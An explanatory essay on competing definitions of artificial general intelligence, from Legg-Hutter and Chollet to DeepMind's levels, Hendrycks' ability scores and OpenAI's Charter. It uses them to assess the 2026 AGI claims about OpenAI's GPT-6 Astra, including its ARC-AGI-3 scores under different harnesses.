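# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, and why PhD-level AI does not establish it

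## What the term means and why it is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at or above the human level. Most people who use the term would accept that definition, but they disagree about how broad the ability has to be and which humans set the level, so two people can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. A small group of researchers brought the term into use in the early 2000s, when few of their colleagues took the idea seriously. In September 2026, two of the best-known executives in the AI industry said AGI was here.

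OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was giving his own view, and OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, as Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from the briefing that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that users could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified.

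Three days later, Jensen Huang made the claim without hedging. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, and added that another 400,000 chips were coming online. Brockman answered that the world was moving into the AGI era whether one credited this model, the last one or the next one. ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces both posts. Brockman's answer is an odd way to describe crossing a threshold, because if the era has begun, some system ought to have begun it.

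The AGI Society, a researchers' association with its own conference and journal on AGI, replied on September 10. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it noted that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Society then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 to the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the imitation game, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities. No test on the list is generally accepted as the test for AGI.

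The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which quotes the remark, agrees that Huang never defined the term but argues that AGI is already here in a weak form. It says critics such as Marcus keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human.

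In March 2026 Huang accepted a definition of AGI from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who proposed that AI would qualify if it could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that AI had already reached that point, but added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero (Geo News, 2026). By his account, then, AI passes Fridman's test but would fail a more demanding test of the same kind. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he has a commercial interest in the claim. That interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a good reason to ask exactly what he was claiming.

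OpenAI's leaders did not agree either. About a week before the launch, the chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system that deserved the name by the end of 2026. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at about the same time that the company was 80% of the way there. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, collects these statements and counts three answers from one company within ten days. All three presumably knew what OpenAI's models could do, so it seems more likely that they disagreed about what AGI means than about the facts. Brockman made a similar point in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, and no such moment came.

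### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a nanotechnology conference in November 1997. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence would upset military planning far more than the Pentagon expected. The term, which hardly anyone noticed, referred to machines that could take the place of human brains in jobs such as running a factory, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

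A second group came up with the term independently about five years later. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he didn't love it but found it better than the alternatives. He dates the book to 2005, but the usual date is 2007, which Bergmann and Downie (2024) also give in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. Gubrud's earlier use came to light around 2005, when a stranger in one of the community's online discussions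 said that the term was his.

The new name included "general" because by 2000 people were applying "artificial intelligence" to systems that do only one job, such as chess programs and spam filters. Researchers call these systems narrow AI. Goertzel's circle wanted a name for the older ambition of building a machine that could do more or less anything. That ambition was out of fashion. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was taken for "a nutcase". Human-level intelligence, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", mattered less to this group than one might guess, because they expected machines to surpass it.

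Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and people like him brought the term into business. OpenAI put it at the center of its Charter, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, dates to April 2018. The Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, OpenAI insisted on an unusual condition: if its board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology. By Huxiu's account, the contract never spelled out what AGI was. In 2023 the two companies added a second trigger, a profit of around $100 billion, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the whole arrangement with fixed dates, 2032 for Microsoft's license and 2030 for its share of revenue.

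A year before September's claims, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could have cut off Microsoft, its largest partner, from future models, so Microsoft would have had reason to want an exact definition. By the time Brockman spoke, the term no longer had contractual force. Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term. That may be too harsh on Brockman, who could be sincere, but people at OpenAI no longer had to defend a definition of AGI in order to use the term.

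### Models, agents, benchmarks and harnesses

Claims about AGI are claims about particular software, such as Astra and its rivals, which are built around a language model. Developers make a language model by having a program predict the next word in enormous amounts of text and adjusting the program's internal numbers to improve its predictions. To predict well, the program needs grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, since the next word in a chemistry textbook depends on chemistry. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers. The resulting model takes in text (and nowadays images) and produces more text, and on its own it stops once it has answered a question.

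An agent is a model set up to act over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI's launch video showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Unlike answering a single question, this work requires the agent to keep track of its goal through dozens of decisions, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps.

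Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Almost every argument about Astra involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. In each test, an agent enters a small game-like world it has never seen, with no instructions. Its score depends on whether it works out the rules and the goal, and then reaches the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these worlds.

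Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's standard harness, which produced the lower score, discards the model's private reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The other harness, specific to OpenAI, let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and with it Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* rightly says that the higher score needs a caveat about the harness every time anyone quotes it. The lower score is more useful for comparing Astra with rival models, and the higher one for seeing what Astra can do under favorable conditions.

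The result is striking, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote, "We are not claiming that it is AGI," as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The benchmark uses closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike most real-life situations.

It is also easy to credit Astra with work that another model did. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model produced the proof, and that Astra formalized and verified it. The proof was still open to independent scrutiny when the Society wrote. It is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but only the formalization and verification bear on whether Astra is AGI.

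### Breadth and level

Much of the dispute comes from confusing breadth with level. Breadth, or generality, is the range of different tasks a system can do, and level is how well it does any one of them.

Musser compares a pocket calculator with the first large language models to show that a system's level of performance can be high while its breadth is low, or the reverse. The calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any human, but it can only do arithmetic. The early models could attempt poems, recipes, translations and computer code, but did most of it badly. Progress in level also needn't bring progress in breadth, or vice versa. A calculator with twice as many digits, for example, is no broader than before.

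People who define AGI mainly by breadth can date its arrival surprisingly early. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued with the computer scientist Peter Norvig in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view, and complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. By his definition, AGI arrived about three years before Brockman and Huang said it had.

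Others want both breadth and a high level, and some want a further quality that neither scale captures well. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the entire internet to learn. Goertzel, one of the people who gave the field its name, hesitates to apply the term. He has been working with Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

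The two scales also complicate the idea of a single "human level". Unlike a narrow system with one task, a broad system has a separate level for each task it can attempt, and these levels may be far apart. Anyone who calls such a system human-level is summarizing many separate results, and has to decide which ones count and whether a very high one can make up for a low one. They also have to choose which human to compare it with, such as a typical adult, a working professional or the best specialist alive.

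The first question is what AGI means. Some definitions are based on mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns, and others on the work it can do, so a system can meet one definition and not another. The second question is what an expert score shows. Companies like to describe their models as "PhD-level", usually because of high scores on exams that specialists wrote. Such a score is evidence of a high level of ability at something, but it doesn't show how broad that ability is. The third question, probably the one most people outside the field care about, is about jobs. "AGI has arrived" sounds like a prediction that employers will soon need far fewer people. Whether it is one depends on what the speaker meant by AGI, and on what happens between a system being able to do a task and an employer deciding to do without the person who does it now.

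## Definitions by mental ability and by learning

In 2007, a few years after Shane Legg suggested the name AGI, he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence meant to apply to people, animals and machines. Legg later worked on two more definitions at Google DeepMind, and the AI researcher François Chollet wrote a rival one, partly in opposition to the 2007 formula. All of these, like a 2025 definition from a large group of mostly academic researchers, describe AGI by what a mind can do or learn, regardless of what that is worth to an employer.

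### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned each part of it into mathematics. The result is a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total can't exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.

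The remaining term is a weight that halves with each additional bit of K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its weighted rewards over every environment.

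Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does have a gap, because Occam's razor is a rule about how to guess, and the environments people care about, such as hospitals, needn't be simple.

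The formula gives a sensible result for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue's expected reward is very high in chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that records what reward followed each action and usually picks the action that has worked best. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue because it would pick up simple regularities in a vast number of other environments.

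Much of the human brain is specialized for processing input from the senses, and Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well a person would do across all computable environments. They suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. So the formula doesn't guarantee a high score for people, the one agreed example of general intelligence.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a person or for Astra. To establish K for an environment, one would have to show that no shorter program describes it, which means finding out what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. So even after finding a short description, one can't in general be sure it is the shortest. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but Legg and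 Hutter acknowledge that this can reverse the ranking of two agents.

They reply that a definition needn't double as a practical test. Mathematicians have a useful definition of randomness, even though no finite set of checks can confirm that something meets it. That seems right, but nobody can measure universal intelligence exactly, and its scale doesn't specify a human level, so we can't use it to settle whether AGI arrived in September.

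### Efficiency at learning

Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, objected that AI researchers were in practice measuring skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers who know a task in advance can make a system as skilled at it as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. Skill gained in either way doesn't show that the system could cope with a task its developers hadn't foreseen.

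Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to take account of what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet calls the last of the three quantities generalization difficulty, and defines it as a fraction:

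$$GD = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol})}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}$$

H is the shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter call K. Sol is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does perfectly in training. The numerator is the length of the extra program needed to produce Sol from TrainSol. If Sol takes 1,000 bits and producing it from TrainSol takes another 300, GD is 300/1,000, or 0.3. If TrainSol also passes the test, GD is 0, and passing is no evidence of the system's ability to adapt.

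This definition excludes Deep Blue, as the older one did, because IBM's engineers supplied the chess knowledge. It is harder to apply to a veteran surgeon who knows a great deal but no longer learns new techniques quickly. By Chollet's measure, most of what makes the surgeon impressive is a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but describes efficient learning as one manifestation of it. Chollet would probably not object, since he says that many definitions may be valid and offers his as a useful one.

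Chollet's quantities also depend on shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are his practical substitute. The designers try to hold test-takers' priors fixed, rather than measure them, by using only knowledge that people seem to have from birth. This includes the persistence of objects, the idea that some things act toward goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The tasks require no language or schooling. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

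AI systems did poorly on these puzzles for years, then improved quickly. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions. ARC Prize lists a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions the player takes. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation had 458 people play, and that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

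In spring 2026 the best models could barely play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one that preserves its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. With its reasoning preserved, and at its highest effort setting, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. By late November other companies' models also had near-perfect scores on the leaderboard, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

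### Which score belongs to Astra

OpenAI had been complaining about the standard harness for more than a month before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it pointed out that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so the model had to work the game out again after every move. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

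TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes Astra's 99.9% to the harness, based on the gap between Astra's scores. It correctly says that the widely repeated comparison with Sol's 7.8% mixes two harnesses, and that the fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7%. But the harness can't be the whole explanation, because much the same changes raised Sol's score only to 38.3%. This comparison is rough, since the two models played different sets of games. TNW's better evidence is Nvidia's custom harness, with which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level.

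Chollet's definition suggests that a harness is fair if it doesn't bring in knowledge of the games. A harness that contained hints about mazes would raise the score by supplying knowledge, as Chollet warned. The only information about a game in Astra's preserved reasoning is what Astra worked out by playing it. The human testers also kept their thoughts from one move to the next, so 99.9% is the better score for comparing Astra with people.

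Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, also favor judging the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a calculator made its owner more intelligent, so they propose giving the people in the comparison the same tools. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that fails this condition, because it let Astra write and run code while the human testers had no code interpreter, or even a scratch pad. In one maze game, Astra wrote a maze solver and then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols.

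ARC Prize still maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where a model can carry information forward only in the notes it writes. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notebook to rely on would probably do badly too, and it would be odd to conclude that they had become less intelligent. The standard harness seems to test a real ability, which is how well a model can write down what it will need later, but that ability is narrower than learning.

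### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmark consists of closed, rule-bound games that ordinary people can solve. A model that fails at them lacks some human ability, so a low score is strong evidence against AGI. But no single benchmark can establish that a model has AGI, and a perfect score on this one shows only that the model has no gap in these games. ARC Prize acknowledged this limit of a perfect score when it launched the benchmark, well before any model had achieved one.

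*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the worry that the ARC tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize's leaderboard partly supports this. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, scores 90.2% and 10.05%. If ARC-AGI-1 measured learning in general, we would expect those models to do far better on ARC-AGI-3. Astra and its closest rivals do well on all three versions of the test, which weakens the objection in their case but doesn't remove it.

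Counting actions measures only one part of efficiency, which is how much experience Astra needed within each game. It leaves out cost and how much Astra practiced similar games in training. Chollet's definition requires accounting for that practice too, but outsiders can't check it. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or at least $139 per game, since it covered at most 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

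The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The appeal of the earlier tests was that ordinary people could do them, and ARC Prize set the human standard by paying members of the public to play games for 90 minutes. Most people have never improved an AI system or invented anything of note, so if AGI has to pass tests like these, the standard is no longer what an ordinary person can do.

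### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a grid that rates performance and generality separately. They define performance as how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen threshold. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes both definitions. The grid has two columns, narrow and general, and a system in the general column must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

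The rows run from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, Superhuman, which means better than every human. The levels in between are Emerging, roughly the level of an unskilled person; Competent, at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults; Expert, the 90th percentile; and Virtuoso, the 99th. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a Virtuoso in the narrow column. The chatbots of around 2024 were only Emerging in the general column, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recount in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

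A general system has to reach the threshold on most tasks, so an uneven system's rating depends on what "most" means. A system might perform at the 99th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and at the 40th percentile on the other 40. It would be a Virtuoso AGI if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if "most" means nine tenths. The rating also depends on who picks the 100 tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who said that the grid treats generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees of it instead.

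The 2026 framework from Burnell and colleagues, with Legg again among the authors, divides general intelligence into ten faculties and has no single rating. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

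For each faculty, evaluators would give the AI a varied set of tasks that it can't have seen in training, and have an outside party audit the tasks. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show the share of those adults that the AI outperforms in each faculty. A system below the median in any faculty would probably be unable to do some things that most people can do, while one above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures everything that humans can do.

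This avoids the problem with "most tasks", because strengths in other areas can't hide a weakness. But the profiles that Burnell and colleagues published are of imaginary systems. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition were largely missing, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build them. Until evaluators have those tests, they can't use the framework to judge Astra.

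### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score real models against that definition. Gary Marcus, who complained that Huang had offered no definition, is a co-author.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most modern IQ tests follow this theory. One standard version has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues removed six physical or sensory ones, leaving ten that suit a digital mind, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Each of the ten is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100%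 means AGI.

The scorers divide each ability into smaller parts and assign points to each. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, is worth 10 points: 2 for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind examples), 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 earned 7, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adapting to unstated rules. The totals for the two models were as follows.

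| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

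These figures are now out of date. In August 2026 the authors' website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full scoring of a later model. In 2025 Adam Khoja, one of the authors, forecast an even chance of a 95% score by the end of 2028. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives the reasoning behind this forecast, and Khoja has since said that newer models make him more confident of it.

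The table lets readers work out what the achievements of 2026 would add to GPT-5's score. GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, as OpenAI mentions in its post about ARC-AGI-3. That would add nothing, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, which here means school subjects up to calculus. A perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 would count mainly as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost only 3 points. So a model that could prove famous conjectures and win every ARC game, but otherwise matched GPT-5, would score at most about 60%, up from 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score to reward breadth, and extra depth in a subject where a model already has full marks doesn't make it broader.

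Because the abilities are weighted equally, a model with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, even though, like a person with severe amnesia, it could not retain anything about its job from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case and recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages that punish imbalance. Each ability x gets a score from 0 to 1, and the average is

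$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. When p is one half, strong abilities make up less for weak ones, and GPT-5 scores 49%. As p approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any ability is zero. Combining the scores over a range of p gives GPT-5 about 24%. GPT-5's underlying results are the same in every case, and only the assumption about how far a strength can make up for a weakness changes. The amnesia case suggests that the ordinary average is too generous, but no value of p is obviously correct.

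Researchers also disagree about how to assess memory, and better arithmetic can't resolve this. Engineers often compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it long records of past work or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would judge the system with its built-in tools included. An agent that keeps good notes on disk might therefore pass Burnell and colleagues' memory test but fail the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument if notes stop working well over weeks of accumulated work, as they expect. Otherwise, it is hard to see why it should matter how the system remembers.

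### The argument that AGI is already here

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared that AGI had arrived, because language models could already discuss almost any topic and perform a wide range of tasks, in many languages and increasingly with images as well as text. They compared these models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that historians still count as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Earlier in 2023, Microsoft researchers had made a more cautious claim in a paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how that paper showed GPT-4 solving new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

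Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists things that should have been easy for a general intelligence but that the leading models still couldn't do. They couldn't beat Pokémon, a children's video game that takes several days, and they were weaker than human experts at original research and at running a company. Part of this list is now out of date. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed. The model's graph theory result is also original research by any standard. But the models of 2023 could do neither, so the objection still counts against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim, which was about those models.

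Their best defense is that they never claimed a high level of ability. Google DeepMind's grid also put those chatbots in the general column, on the Emerging row, so its researchers agreed with them about the chatbots' breadth but disagreed about whether breadth alone is enough to call a system AGI. The ENIAC comparison is weaker than it looks, because the term "general-purpose computer" has a precise meaning, which is a machine that can run any program given enough time and memory. Nobody has an equally clear test for when a mind is general.

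Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses a much stricter definition. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the rare ones. He has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost everyone who has ever lived would fail this test, because Hassabis's standard is what human brains have been shown to be capable of, not what a typical person can do. A system couldn't pass the test by imitating existing work, which is an advantage. But a system could do every job in a typical office and still not meet his definition.

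### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and that people don't notice the problems they can't solve. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but said the brain's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

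LeCun replied with a calculation. Suppose the optic nerve carries a million signals, each either on or off, and a visual task means assigning a yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. There are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 such tasks. If the brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, it can have at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10^15 different arrangements, so brains can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of the tasks.

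The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that people aren't universal, which Hassabis had already accepted. Nearly all of those tasks have no pattern, so a person could do them only by memorizing an astronomically long list of effectively random answers, and being unable to do that is not much of a limitation. Legg and Hutter's formula would give each of these tasks almost no weight, because no short program describes a task without a pattern.

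Chollet made a more persuasive version of LeCun's point earlier, in 2019, using problems that do have structure. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They handle shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares this with physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, and scores on tests of these abilities would correlate, but nobody would expect them to cope on the surface of Venus. Human intelligence is general in the same limited sense, covering far more than our ancestors needed but only a small part of what is possible.

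LeCun came to describe his dispute with Hassabis as largely one of vocabulary, and he seems to be right, since neither of them thinks that people can solve every problem. It still follows that "general" in AGI has to mean general over tasks that matter to people, so a definition needs to say which tasks those are. This counts against using universal intelligence as the standard for AGI, but not against definitions built on lists of human abilities, which were only meant to cover those abilities.

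These definitions are still open to the objection that "human level" doesn't specify which humans. Google DeepMind's grid uses skilled adults, its later framework uses people who finished secondary school, and Hassabis in effect uses Einstein. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, but they explain that 100% stands for someone who has mastered everything on their list, so many people with degrees would presumably fall short. One can answer the objection by naming the comparison group and reporting where the AI falls within it, as Burnell and colleagues propose, but the choice of group can still determine whether the AI counts as AGI.

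On ARC-AGI-3, for example, ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of humans collectively. OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, and the estimate may not cover exactly the games that Astra played. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra scored higher than the average tester, with 62.7%, even in the harness that made it forget its reasoning after every move.

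## Definitions by the work a system can do

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition is based on work rather than mental abilities, which avoids the problem that a system could do well on every test of memory and reasoning and still be no use to an employer. How a system does the work doesn't matter, so one with no long-term memory of its own would qualify if it could do the work that well. As Wu (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, the definition also doesn't require consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking.

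### What the Charter requires

The Charter doesn't specify how much autonomy counts as "highly autonomous". Business Standard takes it to mean doing the work without a human directing every action. That is a low standard, since an agent that stopped for approval once an hour would meet it. On a stricter reading, a person assigns the work and sees only the finished result. Few human employees would meet that standard, because most have a manager and ask colleagues for help. The fairest comparison is probably with the supervision a competent person gets in the same job, but that varies widely between jobs.

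"Outperform" means doing better than people, not just as well. Paraphrases of the Charter often weaken this requirement. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. Under that version, matching human performance is enough, and physical work and autonomy are left out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also requires only work "at or above human level", and it emphasizes task performance rather than autonomous pursuit of goals.

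The Charter doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with either. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) lists several possibilities for definitions like this one, including the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person and an average of all humanity. For paid work, the natural choice is whoever would otherwise do the job. Most adults can't practice tax law, so a program that beats a random adult at it may still be worse than every tax lawyer.

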